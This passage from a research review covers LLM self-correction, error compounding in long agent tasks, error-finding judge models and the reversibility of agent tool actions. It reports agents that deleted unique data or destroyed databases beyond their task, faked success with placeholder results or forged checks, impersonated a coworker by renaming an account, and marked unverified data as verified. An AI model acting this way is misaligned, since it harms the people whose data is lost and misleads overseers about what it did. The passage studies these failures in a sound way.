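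This is good evidence of a latent ability, but the 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models overlook errors in ordinary use. When Tsui put three small models' own errors in the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors they knew enough to catch. Even so, these models left about nine in ten of their natural errors uncorrected, whether the errors appeared in the user's message or in their own output.

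The two versions also differ in where the error appears, not only in who appears to have made it, and Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these effects. A user's message calls for a new reply, but "The answer is 3" is a natural place for a reply to end. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from models stopping too soon, in which case "Wait" would help simply by making them continue. Because every problem contained an error, the benchmark also doesn't measure how many right answers a model would abandon after "Wait".

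### Where the blind spot might come from

Tsui argues that models miss their own errors because they see few examples of self-correction in training. Developers teach a model to answer questions partly by showing it finished answers, and the people who write or rate these prefer answers without false starts. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several training datasets. The typical example in the ordinary instruction datasets contained none, while the median counts in two large collections of text from reasoning models were 30 and 170.

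Tsui then trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 5,306 examples of such reasoning, nearly all of them on subjects other than mathematics. On the GSM8K problems, its accuracy after an error in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average across the three sets. Part of that reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting the user, which also improves the ratio. Its accuracy there fell from 65.2% to 55.6% on GSM8K. But most of the improvement came from better self-correction. This kind of training can therefore reduce the blind spot, which makes a shortage of such examples a plausible cause.

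Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and adding the word "Wait" closed much of the gap for non-reasoning models. Averaged over the three sets, it raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy after its own errors from 56.7% to 90.2%. R1, the reasoning model built on V3, scored 90.8%.

Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models. The average difference between a model's internal activations in the two versions gives a direction that represents whose turn it is to speak. Shifting Llama's activations along this direction, towards their state when the error is the user's, raised its accuracy on the GSM8K problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. A random shift of the same size raised it to only 2.8%. But 31.4% is less than half of the 65.2% the model reached when the error really was in the user's message. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work in some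 other way.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tests a related remedy, presenting a model's own claim as someone else's. This produced more corrections than telling the model to distrust itself or repeating the claim. It mainly helped models that otherwise caught few errors, and each setting had only 30 trials. Something else also has to find the wrong claim before the method can be used.

A simpler version has the model review its work in a new session, where the work arrives as outside text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) suggests that this avoids the blind spot but does not measure whether it does. A new session with the same folder listing would not help the disk-cleaning agent, because the listing does not mention the invoices.

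### A tentative mathematical explanation

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a more general cause. They treat an error as a small disturbance in a model's internal activations and ask whether it grows or fades as the model continues writing. They measure this with the spectral radius, ρ. Roughly, a disturbance can keep growing if ρ is above 1 and dies away if ρ is below 1. They claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because a growing error also distorts the model's judgement of what is right. They report a ρ of 1.31 and a blind spot of 64.2% for a Llama model, compared with 0.81 and 9.8% for a model with reasoning training.

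The theory has trouble explaining why "Wait" triggers correction. It predicts that a word will do so if the relative size of the disturbance it causes exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). When ρ is 1.31, this threshold is negative, so any word would trigger correction, and Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous whenever ρ is 1 or more. To reproduce Tsui's result, they use a ρ of 0.95, at which their theorem predicts no blind spot. Their proof also derives that the disturbance must be smaller than the threshold, but then concludes that it must be larger.

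Petrova and Vejsiu's theory also doesn't match Tsui's experiment. It assumes that an outside error enters as fixed text while a model's own error arises as an internal disturbance, but Tsui wrote both errors into the text. The link Petrova and Vejsiu report between ρ and the blind spot may be worth testing independently, but so far their theory explains neither the blind spot nor the effect of "Wait".

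### How accuracy changes from round to round

Whatever makes a model overlook errors, the effect of a review on accuracy depends on two probabilities. P(stay right) is the chance that a right answer is still right after the review, and P(become right) is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, use them to predict accuracy over many rounds. If a share p of the answers is right before a round, the share afterwards is

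p × P(stay right) + (1 − p) × P(become right).

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the repairs. Accuracy stops changing when this expression equals p. Solving for p gives

limit = P(become right) / (1 − P(stay right) + P(become right)).

Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and its limit by P(stay right) − P(become right), which is normally between 0 and 1. Accuracy therefore moves towards the limit from above or below, and the starting accuracy does not affect the limit.

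For example, if P(stay right) is 0.95 and P(become right) is 0.20, accuracy approaches a limit of 0.20 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.80, and its distance from that limit shrinks by a quarter each round.

| Accuracy at start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 84.2% | 82.4% | 80% |
| 60% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 71.6% | 75.3% | 80% |

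A reviewer that spoils 5% of right answers and repairs 20% of wrong ones can lower one model's accuracy and raise another's. If the first model gets 90 of 100 answers right, the reviewer spoils 4.5 on average and repairs 2, which leaves 87.5 right. If the second gets 60 right, the reviewer spoils 3 and repairs 8, which leaves 65. To break even on the first model at the same spoilage rate, the reviewer would have to repair 45% of its errors.

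The same formula can be applied to earlier experiments. The rates at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones with Chain-of-Verification give a limit of about 84%. If those rates held elsewhere, the method would lower the score of any model that started above that limit. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5's changes imply a limit of about 14%. Its first review had already brought its score close to that limit, so a second round would have added almost nothing.

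*MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, shows the pattern the formula predicts. When five models without extended reasoning tried to correct their own answers, they made 342 worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer right answers to lose. When a right answer became wrong, the main cause in 69.6% of cases was that the model had found a problem that did not exist.

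Yang and colleagues tested the theory on eight models and eight sets of questions, though not on every combination. They estimated the two probabilities from a single round and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predictions closely matched the results of five actual rounds. Accuracy rose in most tests, but when they asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model "Are you sure?" about GSM8K problems, its accuracy fell towards a limit below its starting point. They attribute the drop to the prompt lowering P(stay right).

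With a perfect verifier, the model never abandons a right answer, so P(stay right) is 1. Accuracy then approaches 100% over repeated rounds, provided that the model has some chance of repairing every error. If P(become right) is 0.20, a model that starts at 60% accuracy would reach 87% after five rounds. The 2023 experiments that stopped as soon as an answer was right effectively had a perfect verifier.

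### When the probabilities do not stay constant

The formula assumes that both probabilities stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues checked this for Llama 3 and found little change over the rounds they tested. The assumption is easier to satisfy in their set-up because the model receives only its latest answer. An agent usually keeps its earlier reasoning and errors in its context, where they can influence the next attempt.

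Some errors are also easier to repair than others. Suppose a model has 40 wrong answers. It can never repair 20 of them, and in each round it has a 40% chance of repairing each of the others. On average, it repairs 8 of the 40 (20%) in the first round, 4.8 of the remaining 32 (15%) in the second, and about 11% of the rest in the third. These figures ignore any right answers that the model changes to wrong ones. A forecast based on the first round would be too optimistic, because the errors that remain are increasingly ones the model can't repair.

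Li's results suggest that this can happen. DeepSeek-Chat reached its final correction rate of 20% in the first of three rounds, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku kept improving. An extreme case is an agent that repeats a tool call that has no chance of succeeding.

### Many rounds on very hard problems

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* to argue for many more rounds. If the chance of repairing a wrong answer is even slightly higher than the chance of spoiling a right one, the probability of a correct answer approaches a limit above 50% as the rounds continue. Taking a majority vote across many independent chains of reviews should then produce the right answer, even if the model's individual checks are poor.

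Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (trained to imitate its output). On 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a majority vote among 128 separate attempts failed on nine. They then ran 64 chains on each of those nine, with up to 80 rounds of checking and revising, and a majority vote gave the right answer on five. Across all 60 problems, the average accuracy of a single chain rose from 82.8% to 89.3% for the 2024 competition and from 74.4% to 83.4% for 2025.

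One of the nine problems is to find the smallest possible sum of distances from a point to the corners of a pentagon. The model proposed a point where the sum was about 74.37. Its check rejected this because another point supposedly gave 70.07. The true minimum is about 70.91, so the second figure was wrong, but the check was right to reject the first. In a later round, the check found a minimum close to the true value, then wrongly claimed that the minimum could not have the form the question required. The next revision still gave the right answer. A review can therefore be useful even when its reasoning is partly wrong, as long as more rounds can follow.

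Stopping rules can interfere with this. When the process accepted an answer after five successful checks in a row and gave up after ten failed ones, the model solved only two of the nine problems. The process sometimes gave up before the model found the answer and sometimes accepted a wrong one.

These results are consistent with the example in which a model falls from 90% to 80%. In that example, each wrong answer is four times as likely to become right as each right answer is to become wrong. This meets the condition set by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, but the condition only ensures a limit above 50%, and review improves accuracy only if the limit is above the starting point. On the nine unsolved problems, the model was right in fewer than 5% of single attempts, so even a low limit would be an improvement. Voting can also succeed when the limit is below 50%, because right answers match while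 wrong ones tend to differ from one another.

With two model calls per round, 64 chains of 80 rounds require more than 10,000 calls per problem, compared with 128 attempts in the original vote. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from revising answers and how much from extra computation. The experiment also covers only one small model. Every round began with the problem intact, whereas an agent may make an error that no later round can repair.

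### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Li argues that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors, which he calls the accuracy-correction paradox. If so, review would help the best models least. DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate of his three models but corrected only 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li's error depth hypothesis is that stronger models no longer make simple slips, so their remaining errors are deeper, such as misreading the problem. A model that has misread a problem may misread it again when it checks its answer.

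The evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, and correcting three more would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. All three models are also old. To support the hypothesis, Li reports that calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's, but each model classified its own errors, and no person checked the labels. DeepSeek-Chat's percentages also cannot come from all 30 errors, since no whole number out of 30 rounds to 22%, though they would fit a sample of nine.

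Newer results show that a strong model's remaining errors can be easy to fix when the answer is easy to check. In tests by Stav and colleagues, review fixed all of Gemini Pro's few errors on the SAT puzzles but hardly helped it on Humanity's Last Exam, where checking is harder.

Even if the hypothesis is wrong, high accuracy makes review risky because there are more right answers that it could change to wrong ones. At GPT-3.5's accuracy and correction rate, one round of review would raise the score if it changed fewer than about 14% of the right answers to wrong ones, but at DeepSeek-Chat's, the limit is only about 1%.

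## Do agents notice and repair mistakes during long tasks?

An agent may take a hundred steps in a long task, and its later steps build on its earlier ones. Even a low error rate per step can therefore make failure likely unless the agent notices and repairs its mistakes. Recent studies of whole trajectories find that agents often fail to do so, although their chances of recovery depend heavily on feedback from the environment.

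### How errors compound

Suppose a task takes N steps and an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before. The chance of a run without errors is p^N. If p is 0.99, this chance first falls below 50% at 69 steps and is 37% at 100 steps.

That calculation assumes the agent never repairs an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use it only as a baseline and then add recovery. In their model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error the agent could still repair, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails irreversibly with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. The table shows which state a run is likely to be in after 100 steps if q is 3% and b is 5%.

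| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 25% | 58% | 6% | 36% |

The chance that a clean run picks up an error is the same in both rows. When r is 25%, a contaminated run is five times as likely to recover as to fail at any given step, so the agent repairs five out of six errors before they become final. When r is zero, every error eventually ends in failure.

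Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. Which row real agents resemble depends on how often they recover.

### What TRAVERSE found

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 agent trajectories. Most (1,851) came from TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks through a command line. Another 565 came from SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real software, and 102 came from BixBench, where they analyse biological data. The researchers released 1,423 of the trajectories as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

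Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if the agent committed to a decision instead of just reading something, the decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it led away from a solution. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

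Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent made a mistake but still solved the task. Among runs with an identifiable first mistake, 30.5% recovered, and in 38.5% the agent never acknowledged the mistake in its later reasoning. Agents that did notice had usually seen an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

The recovery rate is based on the annotators' labels and each task's pass-or-fail check. The detection figures come from the judgements of a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the agent's reasoning after each first mistake. Rahman and colleagues call both findings directional because they come from smaller samples than their other results. Both findings also exclude 588 runs, 43% of all failures, in which no single mistake decided the outcome.

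Mistakes also tended to follow one another, whereas p^N assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in the software tasks and 5.3% in the terminal tasks. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. The team checked the step-by-step labels behind these figures against earlier datasets, without using a model as a judge. Some of the increase may occur because agents go wrong repeatedly on hard tasks, not because one mistake causes the next.

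An agent can take a correct step after a wrong one without repairing the mistake. In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was labelled correct. The disk-cleaning agent's last step, an accurate check of the free space, would also look correct.

The model that classified the mistakes labelled 46% of first mistakes, but only 35% of all mistakes, as errors of reasoning or planning. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A string of failed commands may therefore result from a false assumption several steps earlier, and correcting the commands one by one would leave that assumption in place.

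### Why software agents recover more often

In the software tasks, agents missed 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the affected runs. In the terminal tasks, which Rahman and colleagues call computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the affected runs. The overall recovery rate of 30.5% mostly reflects the terminal tasks, because they made up nearly three quarters of the runs.

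Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software agent can run the project's tests, and a failing test shows that something is wrong even if the agent has missed it in its reasoning. A passing test then confirms the repair. A terminal agent may see that a command has failed, but it often has no equivalent way to check whether its next attempt fixed the problem.

Noticing the mistake made little difference to recovery within either type of task. Agents on software tasks recovered about three quarters of the time whether or not they noticed, and agents on terminal tasks recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they did not. Combining the two types of task would make noticing look harmful, because most of the noticing happened in terminal tasks, where agents rarely recovered either way.

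The explanation fits the earlier finding that reliable external checks help models solve puzzles. But the researchers did not test the same tasks with and without feedback, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways, including difficulty. Even good feedback reveals only the kinds of errors it checks for. For example, a software project's tests would not detect that an agent had deleted the finance team's invoices from the same server.

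### Damage in successful runs

One of the trajectories closely resembles the disk-cleaning example. An agent was building a software project when it ran out of disk space, so it cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent finished the build, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

Rahman and colleagues looked for other cases by searching the trajectories for suspicious commands and having Gemini 3.1 Pro judge each one in the context of the whole run. It flagged 65 unsafe actions, including 19 file overwrites, 17 deletions and 13 cases of database destruction. It judged all of them unnecessary for the task and 75% irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

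Between 3 and 14 of the solved runs (roughly 0.3% to 1.2%) included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them. The rate is therefore uncertain, but the individual cases show that a run can pass the final check and still cause serious harm.

The annotators had labelled 54% of the 65 unsafe steps as correct. They defined mistakes in terms of progress on the task, so a reviewer using that definition would miss unsafe actions that help complete it, such as deleting someone else's files to free up needed disk space. Rahman and colleagues also report that a simple text search would miss 77% of the unsafe steps, which is hard to reconcile with their use of a keyword search to find candidates.

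Some agents also faked success, for instance by writing placeholder results or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check to catch it.

### Can another model find the mistake?

If an agent misses its own mistake, a second model might find it. Rahman and colleagues gave six models the full trajectories of failed runs and asked them to find the first wrong step. The figures are percentages of failed runs.

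| Judge | Software: exact step | Software: within three steps | Terminal: exact step | Biology: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 45.8 | 29.9 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 32.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 | 32.4 | 22.7 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 31.5 | 27.7 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 24.6 | 39.5 |

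There were only 38 failed biology runs, and they were much shorter, which probably made the mistake easier to find. In the longer software and terminal runs, every judge found the exact step less than a third of the time.

The judges were better at telling whether a run had gone wrong at all, but they were still unreliable. On the software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 17% of the correct runs but caught 32% of the failed ones.

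Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, to do this job using 1,904 labelled trajectories. They first trained it to imitate written analyses that matched the correct labels, then rewarded it for producing accurate analyses of its own.

Rahman and colleagues designed the reward to stop Scout from labelling every step correct without looking for mistakes, a strategy that would usually be right because most steps in a trajectory are correct. They multiplied Scout's accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on wrong ones, so this strategy earns 1 × 0 = 0. Averaging the two accuracies would have given it (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. A smaller part of the reward depended on whether Scout's verdict on the whole run was right.

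On runs it wasn't trained on, Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the larger judges did. It also helped agents complete more tasks by choosing the most promising of several finished attempts. The first column below gives the success rate of a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, and the other columns give the success rate when each model chose the attempt.

| Benchmark | Single attempt | Chosen by Scout | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Gemini 3 Flash |
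|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% | 84.3% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 77.4% |

The gains suggest that specialised training can matter more than model size. However, Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is only about five tasks out of 89, and its lead over Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified is about three out of 500.

Choosing among finished attempts also requires several separate copies of the environment. A company can't, for example, run five agents on its live payroll database and keep only the best result. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could instead warn an agent during a run. That would be more useful for irreversible actions, but Scout would have to evaluate each step without information about what happened next, so its results on finished runs may not carry over.

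### Evidence that agents leave unused

Agents can also miss mistakes when they already have the evidence. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else, spent 81 turns waiting for Alex to reply, and never restored the account's name.

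To see how often agents overlook such evidence, Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together, mostly to answer questions. For each run, an annotator looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure and for anything that contradicted it. The results were striking:

- In 68 runs (72%), contrary evidence appeared before the failure.
- In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had received the evidence but did not act on it. Agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on.
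- In 34 of the 95 runs, the system responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the faulty state, although four removed part of it.

In one of the 19 runs, an agent assigned to check the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. New plans often failed because they changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

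The annotator was a language model, Claude, and nobody measured its agreement with human annotators. As a partial check, Wang and colleagues compared its results with existing human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs. Claude's results were within one step of the human labels in 59% of cases. The two need not match exactly, because an agent can form a false belief before the step that makes failure unavoidable.

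A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out those in which an agent used contrary evidence and went on to succeed. The 88% therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignore such evidence in general. The finding that no response removed the faulty state is even weaker, because the annotator had to choose a fault whose consequences reached the final failure, which would normally exclude any fault the agent had fully repaired.

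Some systems also lost the chance to recover because of problems unrelated to the agents' reasoning. In a separate search of 58 runs from one system, Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had stopped 26 runs. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had produced.

The study does show that having the right information in context is not enough. Its annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state from just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the plan, instructions or stopping rule was already faulty, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

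### When a failed attempt encourages a repeat

Most agent software keeps a failed tool call and its error message in the context so that the model can learn from them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this can make small models more likely to repeat the failed call. The study tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars.

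Gumaan stopped each task just before a tool call that would fail and measured how likely the model was to write that call, then repeated the measurement with the failed call and its error message in the context. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the model always chose its most likely next token, the share of cases in which it wrote the exact failed call rose from 0% to 19%.

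To find out why models repeat failed calls, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked. Models still became much more likely to repeat the call, and its presence in the context alone accounted for 83% of the total effect. Models tend to copy recent text, and the error message did little to counter this.

The possible remedies had quite different effects:

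- An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not help.
- Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect and kept the useful information.
- Deleting the failed attempt and starting again from the earlier context produced the most repetition.

The last result follows from how the models generated text. A model that always outputs the most likely next token will output the same token if it is given the same context again.

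This seems to conflict with the work that led Gumaan to test a clean restart. In 2026, Yang proposed the Context-Contaminated Restart Model, in which an agent is more likely to make an error when its context contains a failed attempt. As Gumaan summarises it, Yang fitted the model to SWE-bench Verified results and found that the error rate was 7.1 times as high after a failure. Treating three attempts as independent would then overestimate the chance that at least one succeeds by 17.4 percentage points. Yang recommends clearing the context before trying again.

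The two findings are compatible if clearing the context removes a harmful influence but also removes the only thing that would lead the model to try something different. A restart could still help a model whose output is partly random, or one that receives a new hint. Gumaan's results may not apply to the much larger models that run most agents. Within the same model family, the effect was weaker in larger models, and two of the six models never repeated the failed call exactly.

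### Training agents to recover

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) reports that, on *ReflecTool-Bench* (Liu et al., 2026), agents are worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising external ones. This matches the blind spot Tsui found in text, and it has led researchers to train agents specifically to recover from errors.

Li and Cai first measured how often Qwen3-8B recovered without such training. They used two benchmarks in which an agent makes a series of tool calls, and GPT-5.6 Terra judged the errors. About 84% of the runs contained at least one error. The agent later recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps, but it corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, it corrected every error in 3.4% of such runs.

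The training method ReflectPO finds runs of the same task that start identically and then lead to different results. A stronger model compares a worse run with a better one and writes a hint about what to reconsider. The agent then continues the worse run with this hint. If it does better than it did originally, training makes its new actions more likely. The method also detects loops, in which an agent returns to the same point without making progress. The hints are absent when the model's weights are updated, so the agent has to learn to recover without them.

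ReflectPO restores the environment to its state at or near the end of the faulty stretch, so the agent may have to deal with the effects of its earlier actions. One part of Agent-Reflex instead returns the environment to the moment before the first mistake. ReflectPO is therefore closer to what an agent needs on a live system. Li and Cai report the best average results on both benchmarks and say that the trained agents could recognise and correct their own errors "to some extent".

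For Agent-Reflex, Dong and colleagues collected 24,510 real error messages from tools and inserted similar failures into training tasks. They also had a simulated user step in after a mistake and explain what the agent should have done. This training raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five tool-use benchmarks from 40.2 to 58.6.

Training raised the model's score on AgentNoiseBench, which disrupts tool results and user messages, from 12.3 to 29.1. The next best method based on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.9. The examples of recovering from a first mistake seem to have helped, since performance fell on both parts of the benchmark when Dong and colleagues left them out. But the trained model was still far behind GPT-5.2, which scored 55.8. Disrupted tool results also cut the trained model's success rate on τ²-bench from 62.1% to 38.4%.

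Training with error messages may not prepare an agent for mistakes that don't trigger one, such as deleting the wrong folder. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible.

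## Which agent actions can be undone, and by what means?

Noticing a mistake helps only if someone can still do something about it. The options depend on the action and on saved copies, permissions, cancellation rules and other people's cooperation. Researchers have tried to classify tools in advance by how their effects can be undone, and have built systems that restore an agent and its environment to an earlier state. These systems work best on files and databases that the operator controls, and are much less effective once an action has reached a bank, a customer or a colleague.

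### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues designed their classes for users who change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions by what it takes to reverse them:

- Idempotent actions leave the world as it was, such as reading a file. (Programmers normally use this word more broadly, for any action that has no further effect when repeated.)
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it.
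- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a later action makes the result acceptable. An agent can cancel a ticket it has booked, for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one. Deleting unique data without a backup is an example.

Suppose an agent has booked a train and a hotel and emailed the itinerary to a colleague, and the user then asks for a different hotel. Zhai and colleagues propose finding the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and going back to just before it. The agent keeps the train, cancels the hotel, sends a correction and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting over while discarding 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

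They also argue that improving the model cannot remove the cancellation fee or restore the deleted data. Only different tools can, such as a booking service that offers free cancellation. This follows from how they define the classes rather than from an experiment, but it correctly places the limit in the tools. A better planner might avoid booking the wrong hotel, but once the hotel is booked, cancelling incurs the same fee however good the planner is.

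### Five classes, and a disagreement about email

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes, from R0 to R4. The calls in the last column are illustrations.

| Class | What recovery takes | Everyday tool call |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes nothing outside the agent | Listing the files in a folder |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Editing a private document after saving a copy |
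| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access to a shared folder |
| R4, irreversible | No available action restores the state or makes up for the change | Emailing a price list to a customer |

The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intentional delivery of content to outsiders in R4, because nothing makes the recipient forget it. A correction is enough for a wrong meeting time but not for a leaked list of salaries, although the agent sends both with the same tool.

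Waghmare and Sufi partly allow for this by letting a call's class depend on its arguments as well as the tool's name. A call that no rule covers counts as R4. They also assume that each call does what the agent requested, so their classes do not cover malfunctioning tools.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

For an action to count as restorable, Waghmare and Sufi require all of the following:

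- Someone or something recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The actor can already write that state back without another person's help.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose the server with the "exports-old" folder has a nightly backup that includes the signed invoices, so the earlier state is on record. If only the IT department can restore backups, the agent cannot write the files back itself, and the deletion belongs in R3. Or suppose an accounting program found the folder empty that evening and notified the auditors that the invoices were missing. Restoring the files would not recall that notice. A log that lists only the names of the deleted files would be weaker than a backup, since it does not preserve their contents.

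An operator can move some actions into R1 by having software save a copy first. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, the software must confirm the copy before the agent acts, and if the copy fails, the action returns to its original class. Their program checks for this confirmation but does not make the copy, so the operator must supply a working backup.

### A draft registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. By these labels, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything do so irreversibly. The labels are draft judgements made with AI assistance, and the team tested only a few by carrying out the action and trying to reverse it.

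Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the registry exactly, while 67 were higher (less recoverable) and six were lower. The disagreements were concentrated in the middle of the scale:

| Registry label | Tools rated | Same rating on review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

Of the 31 tools labeled restorable in the registry, Sufi rated 30 as harder to recover from. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen the change and who would carry out the recovery. The match rate does not measure accuracy, because neither set of labels is known to be right. The review was also not independent, since Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions. Still, members of the same team, using their own definitions, disagreed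 about most of the tools that are supposed to have some form of recovery. An operator should test the recovery before relying on an R1 label.

MCP servers can also describe their own tools with hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". These hints do not specify how to undo an action, what undoing it costs or how long it remains possible. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes, the result differed from the registry for 118 of 481 tools. No combination of hints can produce R2, because the hints cannot represent compensation.

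### Restorations that erase later work

A recovery can do what it was meant to do and still cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a text file, sometimes had a second writer edit it afterwards, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. Each result was the same in all four versions of the file.

| Later edit by the second writer | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file has not changed since | Merge the versions |
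|---|---|---|---|
| None | File restored | File restored | File restored |
| In another paragraph | Second writer's work erased | File left for a person to sort out | Agent's edit removed, second writer's kept |
| On the same line | Second writer's work erased | File left for a person to sort out | File left for a person to sort out |

In a similar case, an agent's tool created a database table, another user added a row to it, and the undo step deleted the table. A test comparing the database with its starting state would have passed, even though the other user's row was lost.

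Git records the history of a software project as commits, which are saved sets of changes. When a contributor had committed after the agent, the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file survived on disk. In each setting, a guard that first checked for later changes preserved the other person's work, usually by stopping the undo.

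Even closing a browser tab can't always be fully undone by reopening it. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor did not come back in any of the three.

Waghmare and Sufi chose a handful of scripted cases to probe particular claims, so their experiments cannot show how often such losses occur in practice. The experiments do show that recovery needs two tests, one for whether the agent's mistake is gone and another for whether everyone else's later work is still there. Restoring a saved copy of a shared file may work perfectly one minute after a mistake but erase a day's work by the next morning.

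### Reversibility in reinforcement learning

The concept of a reversible action is older than language-model agents. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state that preceded it, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *POLAR*. Researchers in reinforcement learning looked for ways to estimate reversibility from experience instead of specifying it for each action.

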